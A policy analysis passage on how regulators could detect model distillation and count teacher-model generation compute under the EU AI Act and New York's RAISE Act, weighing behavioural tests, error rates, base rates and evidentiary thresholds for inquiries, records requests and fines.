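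Using cloud records also raises legal problems, since about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. A developer could also split its work among several cloud companies or use its own data centre, so that no single cloud company would have complete records. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version where developers ask their cloud companies for records to prove compliance. An honest developer might welcome this, but one with an undeclared generation run would have little reason to take part.

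Regulators could also infer compute from how well a model performs, because models trained with more compute generally score better. A distilled student could score higher than expected for its own training compute, which might prompt an auditor to look for an undeclared teacher. But better training methods or better human-written data could also explain the high score.

### Whistleblowers

An engineer who built a dataset may know that the developer left it out of its records, mislabelled it or deleted the rejected samples, and can say which files or invoices would confirm this. The Commission has launched a tool for whistleblowers and another for complaints, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Companies that build products on someone else's model can report the model's provider through a separate channel.

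Erben and colleagues point out that the AI Act applies the EU's existing whistleblower directive to people who report breaches. They suggest that staff of cloud companies should be able to report too. It is less clear how much a European directive can protect an engineer who works in California or China. A regulator also can't control when a whistleblower comes forward, and the absence of reports doesn't show that a developer's records are complete.

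### The Commission's powers

A tip or a suspicious test result is more useful if officials can demand an answer. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests that month. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers and so may have seen the requests, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, which may be the date of the announcement. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

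None of these accounts mentions a question about how a provider counted its compute. The companies that had to explain their training content had published no summary and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Officials can easily notice a missing summary, but they would need some other reason to suspect that a published one left out a dataset.

Once they have one, officials can ask the developer directly whether it trained on a particular model's outputs and request the invoices. The developer can't then blame a lack of space for leaving out a teacher, as it could on a short form. Ignoring a request or giving a false or incomplete answer can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Choi and colleagues assume that developers will lie only if they expect to get away with it. If so, even an imperfect check could deter omissions when the penalty is this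 large.

According to the European Commission's guidelines, companies that haven't signed the code of practice may receive more requests because the AI Office knows less about how they comply. The Commission may also reduce a company's fine because of its commitments under the code.

If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. Article 92, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's website, lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, "including source code". A regulation on how to conduct these evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS reported that the regulation's draft would let the Commission require access to a model's weights and hosting infrastructure.

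With the weights, the experts could run behavioural tests to look for an undeclared teacher. To re-run part of the training, they would need much more, including the training data and earlier checkpoints. Article 92 refers to access to the model but doesn't explicitly mention training data or checkpoints. The Commission might be able to demand them as additional information under Article 91, but a provider could object that the demand goes beyond what officials need.

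The rules also don't clearly let officials search a developer's premises for an undeclared dataset. Mondaq describes a power to inspect premises and interview people, but it applies to AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that made the underlying model. For the models themselves, Mondaq describes only requests, evaluations and measures that follow from them. If a developer leaves a dataset out of every document it hands over, officials may be able to learn of it only from a former employee, a cloud company or the owner of the teacher model.

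## Can the compute be counted once distillation is shown?

After an auditor proves that a developer trained a student on a particular teacher's answers, the European rule still requires a figure in FLOP. Some experts think the teacher's compute shouldn't count at all, and some in industry say that nobody can separate it from a developer's other compute. A developer with good records can resolve much of this, but an auditor with only the finished model can't. In most cases, though, the missing figure would be too small to change how the law classifies the student.

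### The case for leaving generation out

Erben and colleagues, whose 2025 study advised the Commission on compute thresholds, would leave most synthetic data out of the count. They would include a computation only if the answer to at least one of these questions is yes:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create training inputs that depend on the model's current state?

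The answer to both questions is no for a bank of responses bought from a competitor. The developer can store the responses and use them years later to train a different model, so Erben and colleagues see generating them as making a dataset, which is separate from training. If five student models were trained on the same bank, a plain reading of the European rule would add the same computation to all five totals.

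Their example of generation that should count is AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, so leaving out the search would have hidden nearly all the compute. The moves also reflected the system's ability at that moment and would have been much less useful for training another model.

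Erben and colleagues also point out that synthetic text resembles human text. When a developer trains on human writing, the only compute used is for training. Synthetic text adds the compute used to generate it and, arguably, the compute used to train the teacher model. Yet a student model may learn the same thing from a page of text no matter who or what wrote it, and nobody can easily tell from a dataset which model produced which page.

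UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI-graded answers, used 17 models, many of them closed models with undisclosed compute. Even if an auditor knew the size of all 17, the collection wouldn't show how many answers had been rejected. One developer might keep the best of ten answers, and another the best of 100. Erben and colleagues conclude that the number of samples has no consistent relationship to the compute used to produce them.

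This last argument applies to an auditor who starts from the kept text. It is much weaker for a developer whose software recorded every answer it generated, because the developer can add up the total compute without knowing how much went into each kept sample.

The argument from reuse is better, but it treats similar cases differently. Erben and colleagues would count the teacher's compute in classic distillation, where the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities, even though a developer can also store those probabilities and reuse them for any student with the same vocabulary. Under their rule, the compute a teacher uses on a page would count if the teacher supplied probabilities for the page, but not if it rewrote the page as new text.

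The law is also against them. They acknowledge that recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

### Microsoft's objection

An industry paper, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, calls for removing the requirement altogether. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to Germany's economy ministry on 23 June 2025, according to the entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (Lobbyregister, 2025) in the German parliament's lobbying register. A week later, the Commission presented its draft guidelines to the member states.

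Microsoft argues that the compute used to generate synthetic data has "no direct connection" to the data that ends up in a large pre-training run. It says that a developer is unlikely to use a whole synthetic dataset, and that isolating the compute behind the part it uses is "technically infeasible".

In a hypothetical case, one team generates 500 billion tokens for general use. Months later, another team picks 60 billion of them to train a new student model and leaves the rest in storage. The Commission's guidelines count discarded samples, but they don't specify whether the 440 billion unused tokens are discarded or kept for later use. The student's share of the generation compute could be 100% if they are treated as discarded, or 12% if they are not.

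That is a gap in the rule, but a clearer rule could close it. If the second team knows which dataset it drew from and how many tokens it took, it can calculate either figure. Microsoft has an obvious interest in avoiding this work, and its paper gives no example of a failed attempt or estimate of the cost. The paper also calls training compute "readily trackable". Microsoft's technical report on Phi-4 gave a total of about 400 billion tokens for its synthetic datasets, so the company can evidently count the text it keeps.

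### Why the Commission counts private data

The European Commission kept the requirement in its final guidelines, even though it had taken advice from the expert group behind Erben and colleagues' study. The Commission follows recital 111 and prefers a general rule to a complete list of what counts, because training methods vary widely and change quickly.

The exemption for public data partly answers the objection about tracing. A developer that downloads web pages may not know which ones a model wrote, but one that commissioned a private synthetic dataset knows that a model wrote it and usually knows which model. The Commission therefore requires developers to count this compute mainly where someone could have recorded it.

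Another argument for counting generation compute, which the guidelines don't mention, is that excluding it would let a developer move compute out of training and into data preparation. The developer might use 10^25 FLOP to have a teacher write and filter an excellent dataset, then train a small student on it with 10^24 FLOP and report only the second figure. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of training compute gives developers an incentive to comply technically while avoiding its purpose.

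### How much text it takes to change the result

A rough calculation shows how often this dispute would affect a model's legal status. At two FLOP per parameter, a hypothetical teacher with 4 × 10^11 parameters active for each token uses 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The table compares generation compute, excluding prompts, with the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

| What the developer does | Tokens generated | Generation compute (FLOP) | Share of threshold |
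|---|---|---|---|
| Generates 800,000 samples of 5,000 tokens and keeps them all | 4 billion | 3.2 × 10^21 | 0.03% |
| Keeps 800,000 such samples after discarding nine in ten | 40 billion | 3.2 × 10^22 | 0.3% |
| Keeps 400 billion tokens, as many as in Phi-4's synthetic datasets, and discards none | 400 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3% |
| Keeps 400 billion tokens after discarding nine in ten | 4 trillion | 3.2 × 10^24 | 32% |
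| Generates enough to reach the threshold through generation alone | 12.5 trillion | 10^25 | 100% |

The first two rows are typical of fine-tuning on a teacher's answers. Even with heavy discarding, the teacher's work would push a student over the threshold only if its other compute already came to more than 99.6% of 10^25 FLOP. No provider can estimate its total that precisely, and the guidelines don't expect it to. They allow an error of 30%, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model reported at the threshold. To fill that margin, the teacher would have to generate

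(3 × 10^24) / (8 × 10^11) = 3.75 × 10^12 tokens

or 3.75 trillion. A teacher with a tenth as many active parameters would have to generate 37.5 trillion. Even on the higher of the earlier estimates, Alibaba's alleged collection from Claude came to only about 3 trillion.

The ordinary uncertainty in compute estimates may be even larger. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, one based on hardware and the other on the model's parameters, and found that the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers shouldn't have to track minor operations in detail if these add up to less than 20% of total compute. Under that rule, a developer at the European threshold could use up to 2.5 trillion tokens from the invented teacher without tracking their compute in detail.

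Fine-tuning itself also tends to be a small part of the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of its pre-training compute. If a teacher model of the same size had generated every token, and each token was used once in training, generation would have added a third of the fine-tuning compute. But Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and developers have since used more compute for later stages of training. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute after pre-training.

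Synthetic data in pre-training is different because there is so much more of it. If the student sees each token once, the teacher's generation compute as a fraction of the student's own training compute is

r = (P_T / P_S) × s / (3k)

where P_T and P_S are the active parameters of the teacher and the student, s is the share of the student's training tokens that the teacher wrote, and k is the share of its output that the developer kept. The 3 is there because training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one with a model of the same size.

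The 70-billion-parameter student from the earlier example needs 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. If the invented teacher wrote a fifth of those tokens and the developer kept half of its output, r is 5.7 × 0.2 / 1.5, or 0.76. The total rises to 1.11 × 10^25 FLOP, over the threshold.

A developer would find it hard to overlook generation large enough to matter. On chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and 20% utilisation, 3 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 4.2 million chip-hours, or 5,000 chips running for five weeks. If the developer bought the text instead, 3.75 trillion tokens would cost $37.5 million at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens.

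A small amount of distillation can still change what a model can do. Erben and colleagues describe research in which fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school maths problems from 45% to 68%. The extra training took about 2% of the model's original compute. If distillation made a much larger model dangerous, the change might not show up in the compute count. The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities, so it wouldn't have to prove that the teacher's tokens took the model over the threshold.

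### Why a positive test gives no token count

Counting the compute requires knowing how many tokens the teacher generated, which none of the main behavioural tests measures. Their scores depend partly on how much of the teacher's text the student saw, but also on the teacher's style and the student's training settings.

The checkpoint-based test could identify a teacher after only 32 examples, so an auditor who inferred a large dataset from a clear result could overestimate its size by orders of magnitude.

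Repetition causes a similar error. One language model in the Commission's annex trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, or about 10 trillion in total. Suppose the invented teacher had written those 61 billion tokens. It would have needed to generate each one only once, using 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP. An auditor who mistook the repetitions for new text would calculate 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

In principle, an auditor could calibrate a test by training students on known amounts of the teacher's text and plotting how the score rises with the amount. These comparison students would need the same starting model, data mixture, learning rate and later training as the suspected student. For the 15-trillion-token student, five such runs would take more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold the auditor was trying to check. Smaller models would need less compute, but someone would first have to show that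 the same curve holds for large ones.

Even a calibrated test couldn't count discarded samples, because they never affect the student. A behavioural test can therefore contribute only one number to the calculation, P_T, and only if it identifies the exact teacher and someone discloses that teacher's size. The token count has to come from usage logs or the developer's records.

### What the public-data exemption does to the count

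Even after a positive test, the countable generation compute may be zero if all the teacher's text was publicly accessible. This exemption can therefore change the total by far more than the 30% error margin.

In the earlier example of a student with a total of 1.63 × 10^25 FLOP, the teacher generated ten trillion tokens and the developer kept one trillion. If the developer had published the kept text before training, removing the generation compute for that text alone would lower the total only to 1.53 × 10^25 FLOP, still above the threshold. But the Commission reasons that the compute used to generate discarded samples is part of the compute needed to produce the selected ones. By that reasoning, the developer would exclude the generation compute for all ten trillion tokens, and the total would fall to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator could reply that the nine trillion discarded tokens were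 never public, and the guidelines don't settle the question.

Once a developer publishes a dataset, anyone can train on it without counting the compute used to generate it. If the original developer leaves that compute out too, it won't appear in any model's total. This fits Erben and colleagues' view of synthetic data as a shared resource, but it weakens the link between a model's reported compute and the work that made it capable.

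The exemption matters less for data bought from a competitor, which a developer has good reason to keep private.

### Rules that depend on distillation itself

Proof of distillation would be much more useful under a rule that added the teacher's training compute to the student's. Erben and colleagues estimate that pre-training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so under such a rule any student of that model would exceed the European threshold, even one that had learned from 32 answers. But the Commission excludes the training of parent models used in distillation. Erben and colleagues explain that a fair share of the teacher's compute would be difficult to calculate because nobody can reliably measure how much the teacher's training improved the data, or convert that improvement into FLOP.

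A developer might want to prove distillation. Microsoft's paper describes a draft of the EU's code of practice that would have spared developers from repeating some safety work for a "safely derived" model. A model distilled from one that had already gone through the process could have qualified, as long as it scored no higher on general benchmarks and created no new risks. An auditor would then have had to watch for false claims of distillation.

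New York came closest to making distillation a legal trigger, in the version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute, or if it was made by distilling a frontier model and its own compute cost more than $5 million.

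Erben and colleagues estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million. At that price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, a fourteenth of the Act's main threshold. For a student model between those two limits, proof of distillation could have determined whether it counted as a frontier model, and the auditor wouldn't have needed to know how many tokens the teacher had generated.

The auditor would still have had to establish which model was the teacher and how it was used. The teacher had to be a frontier model, so confusing it with a smaller relative could have reversed the result. The bill text from the New York State Senate also limited distillation to supervised learning techniques that use a larger model or its output. A developer that had used a teacher only to grade answers during reinforcement learning could have argued that the clause didn't apply.

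The Act's obligations also fell only on developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million would have brought its model under the distillation clause if the teacher qualified, but that model alone would have left the company far below the $100 million threshold. The clause would mainly have caught distilled models from companies already spending heavily on frontier models.

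On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of New York's Act that removed both the distillation route and the $100 million cost test for models, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York now defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a definition taken almost word for word from California's frontier AI law. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". The definition doesn't mention generating synthetic data, so a developer could argue that the compute a teacher model uses to generate it doesn't count. Cooley notes that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules under the Act and may consider further reporting requirements.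 That office could ask developers about synthetic data even though the definition no longer mentions distillation.

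## How strong a positive test must be before a regulator acts

Under New York's original distillation clause, proof of distillation could have decided whether a model fell under a safety law. Under the European rule, it could lead to a recount of the model's compute, or to a fine if the developer hid the data. Either regulator would need to know how often positive results are wrong, and what besides deliberate distillation could produce a correct positive result.

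A positive behavioural test does not justify a penalty by itself, because the published error rates are too high and come from too few models. It is enough reason to ask a developer for its records.

### Innocent explanations

A student model can learn from another model's text without the student's developer querying that model. In an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek says that it trained R1's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, about 14.8 trillion tokens. It noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

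If such answers made up 0.01% of the tokens, they would total about 1.5 billion tokens, over 700 times as much teacher text as the students in the checkpoint-based experiments received. The trace might still be fainter, because the answers would be scattered through a huge amount of other text. But DeepSeek could have collected them without buying any, and the compute used to generate them wouldn't count because the pages were public.

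Two models may also resemble each other because they had the same teacher. If the auditor leaves that teacher out of the candidate pool, the test may wrongly identify one student as the other's teacher. Even when the pool includes the right teacher, the test can confuse it with its students, as happened when SCOUT, a text-only test, identified R1 as the teacher of only one of seven models.

If model A taught model B, and B taught model C, then C may show traces of A even though C's developer used only B. The developer would have to count the compute that B used to write C's private training data. An auditor who named A as C's teacher could get that figure badly wrong if A were much larger than B.

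The true source may also be a model that the auditor can't query, such as one of the developer's unreleased models. The test may then identify the wrong model, as the checkpoint-based test sometimes did when the researchers removed the true teacher from the pool.

Finally, a developer may have chosen the style deliberately. DeepSeek says human annotators rewrote some of its model's reasoning to sound more natural and conversational, and another model then imitated their edits. R1 uses "I" more often than its predecessor R1-Zero, which tends to use "we" or no pronoun. An auditor who found this habit in R1 might attribute it to an outside teacher model even though it came from DeepSeek's own editing.

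An explanation that clears a developer of one accusation may not clear it of another. For example, a developer that downloads an open model and uses it to generate private training data may not have broken any contract, but it still has to count the compute this took.

### Models that give another model's name

Users often suspect distillation when a chatbot calls itself ChatGPT or Claude. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek. In one conversation, Spark appeared to acknowledge that OpenAI had developed it, and it sent a user who asked for technical details to an OpenAI page. Some people concluded that Spark was ChatGPT under another name. iFlytek denied this, saying it had trained Spark on widely used datasets that happened to contain OpenAI links.

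Li and colleagues tested 27 models and found that seven gave a wrong identity. They compared the models' outputs and, because these differed clearly, concluded that the models had made up their identities and were not copies. The comparison is good evidence that nobody had simply renamed another company's model, but weaker evidence against distillation, because a student's answers can differ a lot from its teacher's. Wadhwa and colleagues found that similarity between answers barely helped to identify a teacher.

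A larger and more recent survey, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, put 32 questions to each of 102 models, repeating some for a total of 56 requests per model. It counted a model if even one response contained another model's name, and found 36 or 38 such models (the post gives both figures). Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave another identity in 39% of its responses, and introduced itself as Claude when a user wrote "hi". This seems consistent with Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude.

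But Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 also misidentified itself. It answered "ChatGPT" when asked in Chinese what it was called, and "DeepSeek" when asked which company had developed it. Anyone who treats Kimi's answer as proof of distillation would also have to conclude that Anthropic trained Claude on outputs from both OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models.

A model may give the wrong name for simpler reasons than distillation. Developers have to teach a model its name, and a model without that training will give whatever name its training data makes most likely for an AI assistant. One commenter on the survey noted that some models trained on text from before 2022 call themselves Siri or Alexa. Hidden instructions can also change the answer, and the survey left out 25 models because every available provider added them.

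A correct name is no more informative than a wrong one. iFlytek had corrected Spark's answers before Li and colleagues tested it, and a developer trying to hide distillation would probably do the same. A wrong name is a reasonable basis for running a better test, but it is weak evidence by itself because it can easily arise by accident and developers can easily correct it.

### The findings on QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

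*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* also applied the checkpoint-based test to models whose teachers, if they had any, are unknown. The results show that a positive test is hard to interpret outside a controlled experiment.

The clearest case concerns QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025. Rawat and colleagues used QwQ-32B-Preview, released in November 2024, as the reference checkpoint. R1, which came out between the two in January 2025, ranked first on both sets of prompts, well ahead of the next candidate. This raises the possibility that Alibaba trained QwQ-32B on R1's outputs.

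The reference checkpoint suits this case because it already wrote out long reasoning, so a general shift towards visible reasoning is less likely to explain the result. The pool of candidate teachers is a bigger problem because it contained no other Alibaba model, and five of the nine candidates (o3, Gemma-3-27B, GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) came out too late to have taught QwQ-32B. R1 was the only earlier candidate whose full reasoning the researchers could see. An internal Alibaba model with similar reasoning could have been the real teacher.

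For R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. The separate test for o1's unusual characters gave a difference of 0.937, compared with at most 0.073 for students that the researchers had trained on o1's outputs. This result is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller base model. In the controlled experiments, the main test identified the wrong teacher when the reference was a base model and students of GPT-OSS had started from an instruction-tuned Llama model.

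The controls for the character test were also easier. In them, Rawat and colleagues compared base models with earlier base models and instruction-tuned models with earlier instruction-tuned ones, whereas the figure for R1 includes everything DeepSeek changed between a small base model and a large reasoning model. The controls therefore don't show how much of the 0.937 would have appeared without o1.

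The GPT-OSS results are the strangest. OpenAI made these models, yet R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest as their teachers, while OpenAI's own o1 ranked low. A more natural explanation than OpenAI distilling its Chinese rivals is that o1 influenced all of these models but ranked low because OpenAI hides its full reasoning. The reference model was GPT-2 XL, from 2019, which Rawat and colleagues themselves consider unlikely to be reliable.

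They describe all three sets of results as a "preliminary exploration rather than evidence sufficient to support definitive conclusions". Their method assumes a single teacher in the last stage of training, and the candidates have probably learned from one another.

One of the six researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distillation and helped fund the work with gifts. The researchers have published their code, so others can repeat the analysis, and they reported the awkward results for OpenAI's own models. Still, an official investigation would need someone without these ties to repeat the analysis.

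### DeepSeek's account of its training data

DeepSeek had already answered the accusation about OpenAI's models by the time of this test. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, appeared in *Nature* on 17 September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that R1's base model would have absorbed any AI-written text already on the web.

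The appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* adds that the company "did not intentionally include" OpenAI's synthetic data in the cooldown phase, the last part of pre-training. It says all the data in that phase came from crawling the web.

These statements are narrower than a complete denial, since one covers pre-training and the other covers reasoning examples. Neither rules out that DeepSeek fine-tuned a model on ordinary answers from OpenAI, or used an OpenAI model to grade answers. The paper names DeepSeek's own models at several steps. R1-Zero wrote reasoning traces, DeepSeek-V3 tidied them, and DeepSeek-V2.5 helped to generate tests for programming problems. However, it says only that "an LLM" imitated the annotators' edits. That was probably another DeepSeek model, but a regulator could ask which model it was.

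Outside experts found DeepSeek's denial plausible. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication" in the *Nature* article that Scientific American republished. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who peer-reviewed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested that DeepSeek's method didn't need OpenAI's examples. That makes the denial more credible, but DeepSeek could still have used the examples.

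DeepSeek didn't publish the training data, so nobody outside the company could check it. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critic of the paper summarises a journal commentary that calls the paper's disclosure of training data opaque.

The public web could explain some resemblance to OpenAI's models in general, but it is a less plausible explanation for resemblance to o1. OpenAI first released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released V3 that December, so o1's text had little time to spread across the web before DeepSeek collected its data. However, older OpenAI models may use the same characters, and the controls didn't include any known students of those models. Either the accusation or the denial could still be true, and DeepSeek's records would do more to settle the question than another behavioural test.

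### How often a positive result would be right

Even a test with a known error rate doesn't directly give the probability that a particular accusation is true. That also depends on the base rate, the share of audited models that really did use the suspected teacher. If b is the base rate, d the share of true students that the test detects and w the share of other models that it wrongly flags, then

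share of positive results that are right = b · d / (b · d + (1 − b) · w)

Suppose an auditor tests 100 models, 30 of which used the teacher. In the controlled experiments, the checkpoint-based test detected the teacher for 13 of 19 students. With unfamiliar teachers, it gave false positives for five of 19. At those rates, it would correctly flag about 21 of the 30 students and wrongly flag about 18 of the other 70 models, so about 53% of its positive results would be correct.

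Nineteen students are also too few to measure an error rate precisely. Five false positives out of 19 give a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 51% for the true false positive rate. At the low end of that interval, 76% of positive results would be correct, and at the high end, 36% would be. When Jang and colleagues reran the test under similar conditions, they got ten false positives out of 19, or about 53%, which is just above the interval.

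SCOUT looks much better, because it detected the teacher of 18 of 19 students on maths and gave no false positives. But a test with a true false-positive rate of 14.6% would still have a 5% chance of giving none in 19 independent trials (0.854^19 ≈ 0.05), so the results don't rule out a rate of up to about 15%. At that rate, 74% of SCOUT's positive results would be right.

The base rate matters as much as the test:

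| Share of audited models that used the teacher | Positive results that are right: 13 of 19 detected, 5 of 19 wrongly flagged | Positive results that are right: 18 of 19 detected, 14.6% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 25% |
| 30% | 53% | 74% |
| 60% | 80% | 91% |
| 80% | 91% | 96% |

The 30% figure is an assumption, since no one knows how many developers have used any given teacher. The rate would probably be lower if a regulator tested every new model, and most of the positive results could then be wrong. Testing only developers already implicated by usage logs would raise the rate, but much of the evidence would then come from the logs, so the regulator would need to check them as carefully as the test.

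Asking a commercial chatbot to judge whose style a student has copied is no better. In maths trials by Jang and colleagues, Mistral Medium 3.1 identified the teacher of 15 of 19 students. When the researchers removed the true teacher, it named a wrong one for six of the 19. With a 30% base rate, about 52% of its positive results would be right.

A second test wouldn't necessarily help much either. If the errors of SCOUT and the checkpoint-based test were independent, two positive results would raise the probability from a 30% base rate to about 88%. But a missing teacher or a close relative in the pool could cause errors in both tests, so the second positive result would raise the probability by less than it would if the errors were independent.

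Forensic scientists often report a likelihood ratio, which separates the strength of the evidence from the base rate. It is the probability of a positive result if the accusation is true, divided by the probability if it is false. The ratio is 13/5, or 2.6, for the checkpoint-based test and about 6.5 for SCOUT with the cautious error rate. Forensic laboratories that put these ratios into words commonly call anything below ten weak or limited support.

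A very small p-value can hide this weakness. In the test for o1's characters, one of the controls was gemma-3-12b-it, a Google model that the researchers didn't expect to have learned from o1. Its p-value was 5 × 10^-11, or one in 20 billion. The difference was therefore very unlikely to come from the choice of prompts, but that figure isn't the probability that Google hadn't used o1. A secret-key watermark avoids much of this problem because its p-value applies to any model that never trained on the marked text, but a positive result still doesn't show how the text reached the developer.

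Researchers can improve the evidence mainly by testing more models. Suppose they want 95% of positive results to be right when the base rate is 30%. With SCOUT's detection rate, they would need to test about 140 independent models that hadn't used the teacher and find no false positives. For 99%, they would need about 730. These controls should include models trained mostly on human writing, models that absorbed the teacher's text from the web, and students of closely related teachers. American federal judges consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence, and the existing trials don't provide one for models like these.

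### What each decision requires

A regulator doesn't need the same certainty for every decision, because some mistakes do much less harm than others. If W is the harm of acting against a developer that didn't use the teacher, and M is the harm of failing to act against one that did, it makes sense to act when the probability of distillation is above

W / (W + M)

The figures below are invented to show how much the requirements can differ. Reclassification depends on the probability that the model's total compute exceeds the threshold.

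| Decision | Harm of a mistake | Invented W and M | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry | Officials waste some time | 1 and 9 | 10% |
| Demanding records | The developer spends staff time and reveals secrets to officials | 1 and 3 | 25% |
| Reclassifying a model | The developer takes on safety duties that shouldn't apply | 1 and 1 | 50% |
| Fining a provider | The developer loses money and reputation | 19 and 1 | 95% |

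If the base rate is 30%, a regulator using these figures could open an inquiry into any of the developers without a test. A test would mainly help it decide whom to investigate first. If the base rate is 5%, a positive result from the checkpoint-based test raises the probability to 12%, which is enough for an inquiry but not for a demand for records.

Demanding records is probably the best use of a positive result. If the test was wrong, the developer can show this by producing its data, which officials have to keep confidential. To check the innocent explanations, officials could ask which models wrote the private training data, whether the developer bought any conversations, and which of its own unreleased models it used. They could also invite the developer to propose other candidate teachers and repeat the test with a larger pool.

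Officials need more than a high probability of distillation to reclassify a model, because the European threshold depends on compute. Suppose there is a 74% chance that the developer used the teacher and, if it did, a 40% chance that this took the total over 10^25 FLOP. The chance that both are true is about 30%. Finding out how many tokens the teacher generated would usually reduce this uncertainty more than improving the test would.

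A fine requires the strongest proof. The AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, and only after hearing the provider's side. A behavioural test can't distinguish a developer that hid a private dataset from one that unknowingly collected the same text from the web. In competition cases, EU courts require the Commission to prove the infringement and give the company the benefit of any doubt, and they may well expect something similar in AI Act cases.

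But a positive result can lead to a fine indirectly, if the developer gives a false answer to the records request that follows. The fine would then be based on the documents that proved the answer false. Jang and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors use their method alongside independent evidence of a model's origins.

A negative result shouldn't end an inquiry either. With the checkpoint-based test's error rates and a 30% base rate, a negative result lowers the probability of distillation only to about 16%. Jang and colleagues also found that further fine-tuning could make an earlier teacher impossible to identify with the methods they tried. If a regulator cleared developers after a negative test, they would have a reason to add such fine-tuning before release.

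Officials also have to decide whether to publish a positive result. Naming a developer as a suspected distiller could drive away customers and investors long before anyone has checked its records. The harm could be closer to that of a fine than that of an inquiry, so the standard of evidence for publication should also be closer to the standard for a fine.
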